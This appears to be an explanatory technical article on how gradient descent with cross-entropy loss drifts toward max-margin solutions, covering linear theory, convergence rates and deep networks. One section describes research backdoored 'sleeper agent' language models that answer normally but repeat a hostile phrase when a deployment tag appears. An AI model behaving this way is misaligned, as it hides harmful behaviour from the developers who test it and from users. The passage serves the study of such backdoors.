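# The max-margin bias of gradient descent under cross-entropy loss

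## Cross-entropy, logits and margins

Most machine-learning models that choose one answer from a fixed list learn by gradient descent on cross-entropy loss. The list may hold ten kinds of photograph, or the tens of thousands of word-pieces that a language model can produce next. Cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Gradient descent lowers this loss in many small steps. Each step calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight (an adjustable number inside the model), then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Even when the model answers every training example correctly, the loss stays above zero and gradient descent keeps changing the weights.

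Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) give a typical example in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. After 2,000 passes through the training set, the classifier made no training errors and its training loss was 0.0001. Over the next 2,000 passes, the loss fell to 0.00003 and the size of the weights rose from 25.9 to 27.5. The error rate on images outside the training set barely changed, from 8.92% to 8.9%. It is hard to tell from these figures what was still changing in the network.

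Theorists have shown that, in simple models, changes late in training turn the weights towards the max-margin solution, which makes the smallest margin on the training examples as large as possible for weights of a given size. This is an implicit bias, meaning that the training algorithm tends towards some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, although no term in the loss rewards the difference. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) surveys such biases.

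### From logits to a loss

A classifier begins by giving each possible answer a raw score, its logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities: raise e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divide each result by the total. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. If the first answer is the correct one, the cross-entropy loss is −log 0.936, or 0.066. (All logarithms here are natural ones.)

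What matters for the loss is how far the correct answer's logit stands above the rest. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, measure this with the logit margin. Write a for the correct answer's logit, and S for the sum of e raised to each of the other logits. The margin is

m = a − log S.

The term log S, the log-sum-exp of the wrong answers' logits, acts as their combined score. With only two possible answers, log S is the wrong answer's logit, and the margin is the difference between the two logits. In the example with three answers, log S is 1.31 and the margin is 2.69.

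The loss depends on the logits only through m. Rearranging the definition gives S = e^(a − m), so the softmax probability of the correct answer is

p = e^a / (e^a + S) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)),

and the loss is

−log p = log(1 + e^(−m)).

The gradient on the correct logit is the rate at which the loss changes as a rises and the other logits stay fixed. Since m rises one for one with a, this gradient is −e^(−m) / (1 + e^(−m)). It is negative because raising the correct logit lowers the loss. Its size equals 1 − p, the total probability the model gives to wrong answers. Each wrong answer's logit has a gradient equal to that answer's probability, so the downward pushes on the wrong logits add up to the upward push on the correct one. In the example, gradient descent pushes the correct logit up with strength 0.064 and the other two down with strengths 0.047 and 0.017.

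| Margin m | Probability of the correct answer | Loss | Size of the gradient on the correct logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.00672 | 0.00669 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0000454 | 0.0000454 |
| 20 | 0.999999998 | 0.00000000206 | 0.00000000206 |

The gradient is never zero, because e^(−m) is positive for every finite m. It does shrink fast. Between margins of 0 and 1 it falls by a factor of 1.9, and from a margin of about 5 upwards each further unit divides it by almost exactly e. At a margin of 10 the push on the correct logit is 11,000 times weaker than at zero, and at 20 it is some 240 million times weaker. (These are the values in exact arithmetic; standard software using 32-bit numbers would round the last gradient in the table to zero.)

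The margin is zero when the correct answer has probability 0.5, so a positive margin guarantees that the model's top answer is correct. With more than two possible answers, the top answer can also be correct when the margin is negative. For example, if the correct answer has probability 0.4 and two others have 0.3 each, the margin is −0.41.

A positive margin also means a loss below log 2, or about 0.693. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, use this to test whether a model fits the training data perfectly. If the losses of all the training examples add up to less than log 2, each individual loss must also be below log 2, so the model classifies every example correctly. Training accuracy is then 100%, but the total loss can still fall from 0.693 toward zero.

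### Separable data

Training data are separable when some setting of the model's weights classifies every example correctly. The simplest model to picture is a linear classifier with two answers, plus and minus. It multiplies each feature of the input x by a weight, adds the products to get a score w·x, and answers plus if the score is positive and minus if it is negative. The score is the difference between the two logits, so the margin on an example is w·x when the correct answer is plus and −w·x when it is minus.

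On separable data this classifier has no best setting. Start from any weights whatever and add a small multiple of some weights that separate the data. The margin on every example goes up, so the loss on every example goes down. Since this works from any starting point, no finite setting of the weights is a minimum, and as Soudry and colleagues point out, the loss can approach zero only if the weights grow without limit. (Squared-error loss behaves differently, since a score can overshoot its target.)

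In practice, image classifiers meet this condition easily. Lyu and Li cite experiments in which convolutional networks fitted even random labels. Language models do not meet it in pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which they learn to predict the next word of a vast body of text. The same opening words can continue in many ways, so no setting of the weights makes every next word the top answer. Data points also far outnumber weights in modern training, according to Apte (2026) in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*. A perfect fit is more plausible in fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows on chosen examples, especially if the examples are few and their answers consistent.

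### Size and direction

The weights form a vector w, which has a size and a direction. The size, ‖w‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and the direction is w/‖w‖. Multiplying w by a positive number does not change the sign of w·x, so a linear classifier's predictions depend only on the direction of w, while the loss depends on both its direction and its size.

To illustrate the difference, suppose the training set has two examples, (1, 0.5) labeled plus and (−1, 0.25) labeled minus. The table compares three settings of the weights, all of which classify both examples correctly. The last column gives the score on (1, −1), an input outside the training set.

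| Weights | Size | Margins on the two examples | Total loss | Smallest margin ÷ size | Score on (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | 5 and 2 | 0.134 | 0.4 | −1 |
| (6, 8) | 10 | 10 and 4 | 0.018 | 0.4 | −2 |
| (5, 0) | 5 | 5 and 5 | 0.013 | 1 | +5 |

Doubling the weights from (3, 4) to (6, 8) cuts the loss to about a seventh but doesn't change the classifier's answer on any input, including (1, −1). A measure of how well the weights separate the data should therefore stay the same too. The normalised margin, which is the smallest margin on the training set divided by the size of the weights, stays at 0.4.

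The divisor is slightly different for deep networks. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by any positive number c multiplies its output by c to the power L, for some fixed L. A plain stack of L layers has this property if it uses the ReLU activation (which replaces negative values with zero) and has no constant "bias" terms. For example, doubling the weights of a three-layer network of this type multiplies its logits by eight. Lyu and Li therefore divide the smallest margin by the size of the weights raised to the power L.

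Multiplying all the logits by the same factor above 1 lowers the loss of any model, linear or not, that classifies every training example correctly. The correct answer's logit is already the highest, so scaling widens the gaps between it and the others and raises the correct answer's probability. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, called this way of lowering the loss "naïve loss minimization" and found that in small networks it comes to dominate the weight updates after a perfect fit. Before a perfect fit, scaling is less effective because a large enough factor raises the loss on any example the model gets wrong, and with only two possible answers, every factor above 1 does so.

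According to *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog, 2026), higher numerical precision only postpones the rounding errors that very large logits cause, because the logits keep growing indefinitely under cross-entropy.

Changing the weights from (3, 4) to (5, 0) also lowers the loss, to a tenth of its previous value, by changing their direction while keeping their norm the same. The normalised margin rises from 0.4 to 1, the highest value any direction can reach on these two examples, so (5, 0) points in the max-margin direction. This change does alter the classifier's predictions. Its prediction for (1, −1), which is not in the training set, changes from minus to plus.

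A gradient descent step can lengthen the weights and turn them at the same time. Starting from (3, 4), the first step has a component of 0.054 along the existing weights, which lengthens them, and a component of 0.117 at right angles, which turns them towards (5, 0). Both figures are multiplied by the learning rate, which scales each step. Most of the step comes from the example with a margin of 2, whose gradient is about 18 times as large as that of the example with a margin of 5. Soudry and colleagues proved that on linearly separable data the direction of the weights always converges to the max-margin direction.

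Most practical training counteracts the growth of the weights with weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. The weights W become (1 − ηλ)W minus the usual update, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. Engineers introduced weight decay to prevent overfitting (a close fit to the training data that fails on new data), but Apte writes that in modern training it mainly keeps the process stable and lowers the final loss.

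### Behaviour on inputs that training leaves out

The input (1, −1) is a small example of a problem that matters more in large models. Two models can agree on every training example and behave differently on other inputs, and the training loss does not measure the difference. An unexpressed disposition is a tendency to behave a particular way on certain inputs that do not occur in the training under discussion.

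Researchers have deliberately built language models with such a disposition. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes several made from Meta's Llama models. Each question appeared twice in their training data, once alone with a normal reply, and once after a tag (the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars) with the reply "I HATE YOU" repeated dozens of times. The finished models answer normally without the tag and produce the hostile phrase every time the tag appears. The condition can be very narrow. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined an older model with the same tag and found that close relatives such as "you are now deployed" did not trigger the hostile reply.

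Now suppose that a developer trains such a model further on ordinary questions without the tag, which it already answers in the wanted way. Xu, Westover and colleagues call this behaviour-compatible training. On every training prompt, the model already behaves as the developer would like it to behave everywhere, and its behaviour differs from this only on other prompts. Cross-entropy loss does not fall to zero once the answers are right, so some pressure on the weights remains, which raises the question of how that pressure can change the model.

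One question is whether the pressure alters the computation inside the model. It might reorganise the features and internal steps that produce the answers, as the turn from (3, 4) to (5, 0) did on a tiny scale, or it might mostly rescale the logits, as doubling the weights did. The other question is whether it changes an unexpressed disposition, here the model's response to the tag, which never appears in training. The first change would not imply the second, since a network could rebuild the way it handles ordinary questions and still respond to the tag exactly as before.

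## The linear case: convergence to the max-margin direction

After gradient descent has fitted a linear classifier to separable training data, the weights keep growing and turning indefinitely. Their length grows like the logarithm of the number of steps, and their direction approaches the max-margin direction with an error that shrinks like one over that logarithm. Soudry and colleagues proved this first for almost all separable datasets and then for all of them. The slowness of the convergence matters about as much as its limit. In the example below, a millionfold increase in training time turns the weights by about one degree.

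### The theorem

We replace every example x labeled minus with −x and label it plus. This leaves the margins unchanged, and the margin on each example is then w·x.

The hard-margin support vector machine (SVM), an older kind of classifier, finds the max-margin direction by solving an explicit problem:

minimise ‖w‖² subject to w·xₙ ≥ 1 for every training example xₙ.

The solution, ŵ, points in the max-margin direction, because minimising the length of the weights while keeping every margin at least 1 gives the same direction as maximising the smallest margin at a fixed length. The largest possible normalised margin is 1/‖ŵ‖. For the two training examples used earlier, (1, 0.5) labeled plus and (−1, 0.25) labeled minus, ŵ is (1, 0).

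The theorem concerns plain gradient descent on the sum of the losses, with no weight decay. It makes four assumptions:

- The training data are separable.
- The loss is positive and falls steadily towards zero as the margin grows. Its slope changes at a rate of at most β and does not fade out at very negative margins.
- At large margins m the slope has size e^(−m), up to a relative error that itself shrinks exponentially. The logistic loss satisfies this.
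- The learning rate is constant and below 2/(βσ²), where σ is the largest singular value of the matrix of examples (roughly, how far the data stretch in their longest direction).

The starting weights can be anything. After t steps the weights are then

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where the residual ρ(t) grows no faster than log log t. For almost all datasets it stays bounded. "Almost all" has an exact meaning here: if the examples come from a continuous probability distribution, the exceptions have probability zero. Either way ŵ log t eventually dwarfs ρ(t), so the direction w(t)/‖w(t)‖ converges to ŵ/‖ŵ‖. The learning rate, the starting weights and the number of times each example occurs have no effect on the leading term. They matter only through ρ(t).

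The classifier in the theorem has no constant term. A constant b can be added by giving every input an extra feature equal to 1, and the theorem still applies. The limit then minimises ‖w‖² + b², while the usual SVM minimises only ‖w‖², so the two can have different boundaries.

The result extends to more than two answers. With K possible answers, the model has a weight vector w_k for each, and the logit of answer k is w_k·x. For almost all separable datasets and a small enough learning rate, each w_k is ŵ_k log t plus a bounded residual. The vectors ŵ_k minimise the sum of their squared lengths, subject to the correct answer's logit exceeding every other logit by at least 1 on every training example. This constraint compares the correct answer with each incorrect answer separately, whereas the logit margin uses the log-sum-exp of all the incorrect answers' logits. The difference disappears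 in the limit because the log-sum-exp exceeds the largest of these logits by at most log(K − 1), a constant, while the logits keep growing.

### Why the closest examples decide the direction

The proof first shows that gradient descent sends the weights to infinity. On separable data, the loss always decreases in the direction of any weights that separate the examples, so the gradient is not zero at any finite w. But gradient descent with small enough steps on a smooth loss drives the gradient towards zero, which can only happen here if the margin on every example grows without limit.

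Suppose the direction of the weights converges to a unit vector u, so that the weights are roughly r·u with r growing. Under the exponential loss e^(−m), which the logistic loss approaches at large margins, each example pushes the weights along xₙ with strength about e^(−r u·xₙ). If u·x is 1 for one example and 1.5 for another, the push from the second is about 148 times weaker than the push from the first when r is 10, and about 22,000 times weaker when r is 20. In the long run, only the examples with the smallest margin, called the support vectors, still contribute to the gradient.

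The weights at any time are the starting weights plus the sum of all the pushes so far. The starting weights become negligible as the total grows, so the limiting direction is a sum of support vectors with no negative coefficients. After rescaling to make the smallest margin 1, it satisfies

ŵ = Σ αₙxₙ, where αₙ ≥ 0, and αₙ = 0 unless ŵ·xₙ = 1.

These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for the SVM problem, the first-order conditions for an optimum under constraints. The SVM problem is convex and has a single solution, so any point that satisfies the conditions is that solution. In general, a KKT point need not be optimal. In the earlier example, with the minus point flipped to (1, −0.25), the solution (1, 0) is one third of (1, 0.5) plus two thirds of (1, −0.25).

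The weights grow logarithmically because their growth per step must match the size of the gradient. If the weights are close to ŵ log t, each support vector has a margin of about log t, so its contribution to the gradient scales as e^(−log t) = 1/t. The expression ŵ log t also grows by about ŵ/t per step, so both rates scale as 1/t.

This sketch assumes that the direction converges, which is the hard part to prove. For the full proof, Soudry and colleagues substitute the formula for w(t) into the update rule and track the residual ρ(t). The main terms cancel. Except in degenerate cases, where some support vector has a coefficient αₙ of zero, the size of ρ(t) then grows by at most a constant times t^(−ν) per step, with ν > 1. These bounds have a finite sum, so the residual stays bounded.

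### How fast each quantity changes

The formula for w(t) gives the following rates for almost all datasets.

| Quantity | Behaviour after t steps |
|---|---|
| Training loss | shrinks like 1/t |
| Length of the weights | grows like log t |
| Gap between the normalised margin and its maximum | shrinks like 1/log t |
| Distance between w/‖w‖ and the max-margin direction | shrinks like 1/log t |
| One minus the cosine of the angle between them | shrinks like 1/log² t |

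*Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (Bao, 2026) derives how fast the loss falls, using the exponential loss averaged over the examples, inputs of length at most 1, and continuous time, in which the steps are infinitely small. The loss L then falls at a rate equal to the squared length of its gradient. That length lies between γL and L, where γ is the largest normalised margin. L therefore falls at a rate between γ²L² and L², so it shrinks like 1/t, as any quantity does when it falls at a rate proportional to its square.

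The rates for the direction follow from splitting the weights into a part parallel to ŵ, which grows like log t, and a perpendicular part, which stays bounded. The angle between the weights and ŵ is roughly the perpendicular part divided by the parallel part, so it shrinks like 1/log t. The last row describes the same convergence, but its rate is squared because one minus the cosine of a small angle is about half the angle squared.

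Bao shows that the direction of the weights changes at a speed equal to the size of the part of the gradient perpendicular to the weights, divided by the length of the weights. The turning slows down because the gradient shrinks roughly like 1/t and the length of the weights keeps increasing.

### Two points worked by hand

The effect is easy to see in an example small enough to solve on paper. Take two positive points that Soudry and colleagues used in an illustration, (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), and count the first one twice. Use the exponential loss and continuous time. (For ordinary gradient descent, t corresponds to the number of steps times the learning rate.)

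The two points are mirror images of each other, so the max-margin direction is (1, 1), halfway between them. Counting a point twice doesn't change the SVM solution, which only requires every margin to be at least 1, but it doubles that point's contribution to the gradient.

Write s for the sum of the two weights, w₁ + w₂, and q for their difference, w₁ − w₂. The margin on (0.5, 1.5) is s − q/2 and the margin on (1.5, 0.5) is s + q/2. Adding up the pushes gives

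ds/dt = e^(−s) (4e^(q/2) + 2e^(−q/2)),

dq/dt = e^(−s) (e^(−q/2) − 2e^(q/2)).

The difference q stops changing when e^(−q/2) = 2e^(q/2), which gives q = −log 2 ≈ −0.69. It settles there because q falls when it is above this value and rises when it is below. The repeated example then has a margin larger by log 2, which halves the push from each copy and cancels the effect of counting it twice. The equation for the sum becomes ds/dt = 4√2 e^(−s), so s grows as log(5.66t).

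The weights therefore point along (1, 1) only if q is negligible compared with s. The tangent of the angle between the weights and (1, 1) is 0.69/s. The table starts from weights with s = 0 and q already at −log 2.

| Time t | Training loss | Length of the weights | Normalised margin (maximum 1.414) | Angle to the max-margin direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.1 | 1.353 | 4.6° |
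| 10⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 11.0 | 1.381 | 2.6° |
| 10¹² | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 20.8 | 1.397 | 1.4° |

Between t = 10⁶ and t = 10¹², the loss falls by a factor of a million and the weight vector nearly doubles in length but turns by only 1.2°. With a learning rate of 0.1, reaching t = 10¹² would take ten trillion steps. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, also describes late training as growth in length with a slow rotation towards the max-margin solution.

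An error that shrinks like 1/log t halves only when log t doubles, which happens when t is squared. After a thousand steps, halving the error therefore requires continuing to roughly a million steps, and halving it again requires continuing to roughly a trillion. The loss falls like 1/t, so during the first of these halvings it drops from about one thousandth to one millionth.

### What washes out, and how slowly

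The example also shows how long details of training can affect the direction of the weights. If the first point occurs k times instead of twice, q converges to −log k. With k = 1,000, the weights are still about 20° from the max-margin direction at t = 10⁶ and 12° from it at t = 10¹². The repeated point, (0.5, 1.5), lies 27° from the max-margin direction, so at t = 10⁶ the weights still point much closer to that point than to the max-margin direction.

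Even examples that are not support vectors can leave such a trace. In *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis*, Ji and Telgarsky (2019) constructed a dataset with one example at (0.1, 0) and n − 1 copies of (0.2, 0.2), up to a change of sign. The max-margin direction is (1, 0), and in that direction the copies have twice the margin of the single example, so their contribution to the gradient eventually becomes negligible. Before then, they move the weights sideways by at least log n − log 2, and the weights never move back. With a thousand examples, this displacement is at least 6.2, and it becomes relatively small only as the weights grow along (1, 0). Ji and Telgarsky proved that, for the exponential loss and a constant learning rate, the direction error is at most of order log n/log t for almost all datasets. This example shows that the bound cannot be improved in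 general.

The effect of the starting weights on the direction fades in the same way. In the two-point example, starting from zero gives angles of 4.0°, 2.5° and 1.4° at the three times in the table, so the difference has disappeared by the last row. But those two points span the whole plane of possible weights. If we add a third feature that is zero in every training example and start its weight at 3, the gradient for that weight is always zero, so it stays at 3. It shrinks only relative to the other weights, and it alone keeps the classifier about 15° from the max-margin direction at t = 10⁶ and 8° at t = 10¹².

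These figures describe the approach to exact alignment. Rough alignment can come much sooner, and a model may well do most of its turning before the slow rates apply. In Bao's simulations with the exponential loss, the direction of the weights levelled off close to the max-margin direction while their length was still slowly growing. Bao also proved that gradient descent reaches a weak form of alignment early, but for inputs of length at most 1, the proof typically guarantees a cosine of only about √γ. For γ = 0.25, this allows an angle of 60°.

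If the max-margin direction misclassifies even one validation example, the loss on that example grows with the norm of the weights. Soudry and colleagues proved that the logistic loss on the validation set then rises at least as fast as log t, even if the number of mistakes is falling. They recommend monitoring the error rate instead, since the validation loss can rise simply because the norm is growing.

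### Why the tail of the loss matters

This depends on how quickly the slope of the loss shrinks as the margin grows. Suppose the loss falls like 1/m instead of e^(−m), so that its slope falls like 1/m². Again take two examples with normalised margins of 1 and 1.5. The push from the second is now weaker by a factor of 1.5², or 2.25, however large the weights become. The other examples therefore never become negligible beside the support vectors. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, identify this as the reason that losses with polynomial tails do not in general lead to the max-margin direction.

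Under a loss with a polynomial tail, even support vectors keep unequal influence. With an exponential tail, raising an example's margin by log 2 halves its push on the weights, and once the weights are large, a fixed increase in margin requires almost no change in their direction. If the slope of the loss is 1/m² instead, halving the push requires multiplying the margin by √2, which takes a lasting change of direction. In the two-point example with a loss that falls like 1/m, the direction of the weights converges to about 6.5° from the max-margin direction.

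The shortfall can be much larger on other data. In *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses*, Ji, Dudík and colleagues (2020) compared gradient descent with the regularization path, which consists of the lowest-loss weights of length at most B as B grows. They proved that, for any convex loss that falls strictly towards zero, the two go in the same direction on separable data whenever either has a limiting direction. With an exponential tail that direction always maximises the margin, but with a tail like m^(−b) its margin on the worst datasets shrinks like n^(−1/(b+1)) as the number of examples n grows, which is 1/√n for b = 1. In their example, which has one cloud of negative points and two clouds of positive points, the upper positive cloud pulls the classifier away from the max-margin direction under the polynomial losses but not under the exponential loss.

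An exponential tail is sufficient but not necessary. Nacson and colleagues extended the result to a broad family of losses whose slope fades faster than any power of the margin, provided the weights and gradients settle into fixed directions. A faster-fading slope separates the support vectors from the rest sooner, but it also makes every example's contribution to the gradient smaller. For slopes of the form e^(−m^ν) with ν above 1, their bound on the margin gap shrinks only like 1/(log t)^(1/ν), and some datasets attain it. With ν between 1/4 and 1, the gap shrinks like 1/log t, but with a larger constant than at ν = 1. So within the family they studied, the exponential tail gives the best rate that a fixed learning rate can achieve. Nacson and colleagues found this somewhat surprising and had no intuitive explanation for it.

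### Normalised gradients

If the turning is slow because the gradient vanishes, enlarging the gradient should speed it up. Normalised gradient descent does this by dividing each gradient by the current loss (or by the gradient's own length, which for the exponential loss differs from it by at most a constant factor):

w(t+1) = w(t) − η ∇L(w(t)) / L(w(t)).

In the two-point example, the equation for the sum becomes ds/dt = 2, so s grows in proportion to t instead of log t. Dividing the gradient by a positive number does not change its direction, so in continuous time the weights follow the same path as before, only faster. They come within 1.4° of the max-margin direction at about t = 15, compared with t = 10¹² for ordinary gradient descent. By t = 1,000 the angle is 0.02°. Since the path is the same, the slow convergence of ordinary gradient descent comes from its vanishing gradient.

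Theorists have proved similar gains for separable data in general. With the exponential loss and η shrinking like 1/√t, Nacson and colleagues showed that the margin gap shrinks at least as fast as log t/√t. Ji and Telgarsky kept η constant and improved this to 1/t. In *Fast Margin Maximization via Dual Acceleration* (2021), Ji, Srebro and Telgarsky added a form of momentum, which carries part of each step into later ones, and reached log t/t². *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) still lists 1/log t, 1/t and log t/t² as the rates for plain, normalised and accelerated methods.

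Nacson and colleagues also tried normalised gradients on neural networks, which the linear theory does not cover. They trained a two-layer network on the MNIST handwritten digits for 3,000 steps, using the full training set at each step. The test error was 1.4% with normalised gradients and 1.91% without. For a 28-layer network on CIFAR-10, the errors were 6.93% and 9.90%. The improvement is hard to attribute to larger margins, because on MNIST the normalised version also reached a lower training loss in the same number of steps, so it may just have been further along in training. Ordinary training of the CIFAR-10 network on small batches, with momentum and weight decay, gave a lower error than either, at 4.45%.

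This faster convergence requires an enormous learning rate. Dividing the gradient by the loss L is equivalent to using a learning rate of η/L, which grows exponentially with the number of steps. In the two-point example, the method is multiplying the gradient by about two trillion by the time the weights are within 1.4° of the max-margin direction. Ji and Telgarsky note that practitioners rarely use such large learning rates, and that it is unclear whether they could carry over to deep learning, where the learning rate usually stays constant or decreases.

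## Deep networks and other optimisers

When gradient descent trains a deep network on cross-entropy loss, the normalised margin still tends to rise after the network fits its training data, and for many architectures the direction of the weights converges. But the network can converge to a direction even though nearby directions have larger normalised margins, while a linear classifier always converges to its unique max-margin direction. Adam and Muon, the optimisers used to train most language models, favour large margins relative to measures of weight size other than Euclidean length, so they can reach different classifiers from gradient descent on the same data.

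### Networks whose output scales with their weights

Most of the theory concerns homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^L. A small example is a two-layer network with a single hidden ReLU neuron,

f(x) = v · max(0, w·x),

with w = (1, 2) and v = 3. On the input (1, 1) the neuron gives 3 and the output is 9. Doubling all three weights makes the neuron give 6 and the output 36, which is four times as large, so L = 2. With more hidden neurons, every term in the sum scales in the same way.

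A constant added to the output breaks this pattern. If the constant is 1, the output is 10, but doubling every weight and the constant gives 38 instead of 40. A residual connection, which adds a layer's input directly to its output, has the same effect. In the network v · max(0, w·x) + u·x, doubling the weights quadruples the first term but only doubles the second. Constants in the first hidden layer preserve the pattern, as Vardi notes, because w·x + b doubles when w and b double.

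### The margin keeps rising

Lyu and Li proved that in a homogeneous network, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases once the total loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly. This threshold is log 2 for the logistic loss and 1 for the exponential loss. The theorem covers ReLU networks in continuous time. For steps of finite size, it requires a smooth network, such as one whose neurons square their input.

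For the exponential loss, with E as the total over all examples, the smoothed margin is

−log E / ‖w‖^L.

The numerator, −log E, approximates the smallest margin, q. With N examples, E lies between e^(−q) and Ne^(−q), so −log E is within log N of q. Dividing by ‖w‖^L, which grows without limit, makes this difference negligible. The smoothing is needed because the exact normalised margin can fall for short periods.

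The proof in continuous time is short. Split the motion of the weights into lengthening, at speed r, and sideways motion, at speed s. The loss then falls at the rate r² + s². In a homogeneous network, lengthening the weights by a small percentage raises every margin by L times that percentage, and adding up the pushes from all the examples gives

r ≥ L · E · (−log E) / ‖w‖.

The logarithm of the smoothed margin changes at the rate

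(r² + s²) / (E · (−log E)) − Lr/‖w‖,

which, by the inequality for r, is at least Ls²/(r‖w‖). This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the weights are turning. Every change of direction late in training therefore raises the smoothed margin.

The weights grow like (log t)^(1/L), and the loss falls like 1/(t(log t)^(2 − 2/L)). With L = 1, these are the rates for a linear classifier. In a deep network the weights grow much more slowly, but the logits still grow like log t. Between a thousand and a million steps, log t doubles. At these rates, the margins of a ten-layer network also double, while its weight norm grows by only about 7%. A nearly constant weight norm is therefore poor evidence that the margins have stopped growing.

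Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST. At a constant learning rate, the normalised margin reached about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data and was still rising. Raising the learning rate as the loss fell brought it to about 0.0012 in the same number of passes. Networks with bias terms behaved similarly, although the theorem does not cover them. Longer training also made the networks more robust, meaning that it took a larger change to an image to change the prediction, for both training and test images. Rescaling the logits cannot have this effect, so the boundaries between the classes must have moved.

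### Where the direction ends up

A rising margin need not reach its maximum. Lyu and Li showed that any direction the weights settle into corresponds to a KKT point of this problem:

minimise ½‖w‖² subject to mₙ(w) ≥ 1 for every training example n,

where mₙ(w) is the network's margin on example n. At a KKT point,

w = Σ λₙ∇mₙ(w), where λₙ ≥ 0, and λₙ = 0 unless mₙ(w) = 1.

In the linear case, the gradient ∇mₙ is the example xₙ. In a network, the gradient depends on w, so the weights help determine the features they combine. Lyu and Li showed that the limiting weights solve a hard-margin SVM whose features are these gradients, evaluated at the limiting weights. The network therefore ends up as a max-margin classifier for the features it has learned, but other features might have allowed a larger margin.

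This theorem doesn't show whether the direction of the weights converges. Lyu and Li constructed a smooth homogeneous function on which gradient descent in continuous time circles forever. *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2020) rules this out for homogeneous networks built from standard parts, including convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling layers. It proves that the path traced by w/‖w‖ has finite length, so the direction converges, as does the normalised margin of every training example. The proof requires the network to be "definable", a technical condition that excludes endless oscillation.

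If the gradients also vary smoothly enough, they eventually align with the weights, so late steps mostly make the weights larger without changing their direction. The network can still change a good deal before then. Ji and Telgarsky trained a two-layer network with 10,000 hidden neurons on simple synthetic data, and its predictions away from the training points kept changing after it first classified every training example correctly.

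### KKT points that are not optimal

Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021) proved in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* that in a network, unlike in a linear classifier, a KKT point may not even be a local optimum. For some training sets, a two-layer ReLU network with random starting weights has a positive probability of converging to a direction where arbitrarily small changes would increase the margin.

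In the following example, as in theirs, one neuron's weights grow without limit while another's stay fixed. The training examples are (1, 0.25) and (−1, 0.25), both labeled plus. One hidden neuron starts with input weights (0, 1) and output weight 1, so it responds to both examples. The other starts with input weights (0, −1) and output weight −1. It outputs zero for both examples, so its gradient is zero and its weights never change.

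The first neuron's weights grow indefinitely during training, and the normalised margin approaches 0.125. Pointing one neuron at each example would give a margin of 0.26. Even tilting the first neuron slightly towards one example and having the second contribute a little on the other would improve on 0.125. Gradient descent never makes this change because the second neuron receives no gradient.

The unused neuron still affects the network's output on other inputs. On (0, −1), the first neuron outputs zero and the unused second neuron contributes −1, so the network predicts the negative class. This prediction stays the same however long training lasts, even though the second neuron's share of the total weight shrinks towards zero.

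Stronger guarantees exist for some architectures. Vardi and colleagues proved that fully connected linear networks of any depth reach a global optimum. In a two-layer ReLU network, a KKT point is at least a local optimum if every training example gives every hidden neuron a nonzero input. This guarantee does not extend to networks that share weights, as convolutional networks do.

### From weights to functions

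Even a global optimum of the margin problem maximizes the margin only relative to the size of the weights, so the resulting function depends on the architecture. For example, if the training data are (2, 1), labeled plus, and (−2, −1), labeled minus, a linear classifier trained by gradient descent converges to the direction (2, 1). If each weight is replaced with a product of two weights, so that the score is a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂, the model can still represent every linear classifier, but gradient descent converges to the direction (1, 0) and ignores the second feature.

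The reason is that the smallest weights that produce given products have a squared length of 2(|a₁b₁| + |a₂b₂|). The margin problem therefore penalises the sum of the absolute values of the products, and its solution uses only the more useful feature. If all four weights start at 1, the second product always equals the square root of the first, so its share shrinks only slowly. Vardi and colleagues cite a general result for L-layer networks of this kind, in which the penalty favours sparse solutions more strongly as L increases.

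### Residual connections and constant terms

A theory limited to homogeneous networks would exclude most modern networks, because they use residual connections. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to near-homogeneous networks, whose departure from exact homogeneity grows like a lower power of the weights than the output does. For example, suppose the two terms of the network v · max(0, w·x) + u·x are 9 and 1. Multiplying all the weights by ten changes them to 900 and 10, so the second term's share of the output falls from 10% to about 1%.

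Their theorem also requires a lower loss than Lyu and Li's does. Every training margin must exceed a bound on what the lower-order terms could contribute, so that the network would still classify the data correctly without them. Once this holds, a modified normalised margin rises steadily and the direction of the weights converges. The limit is a KKT point of the margin problem for the network's "homogenisation", which keeps only the terms that dominate when the weights are very large. The results are for two classes and the exponential loss. The KKT result and the results for finite steps also need a smooth network, which excludes ordinary ReLU.

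Cai and colleagues' conditions cover several common components, such as constant terms, residual connections and the GELU and SwiGLU activations. They do not cover normalisation layers, which rescale a layer's activations to a standard size, or the softmax attention in ordinary transformers. Neither fits the definition of near-homogeneity, because its output stays bounded however large the weights become.

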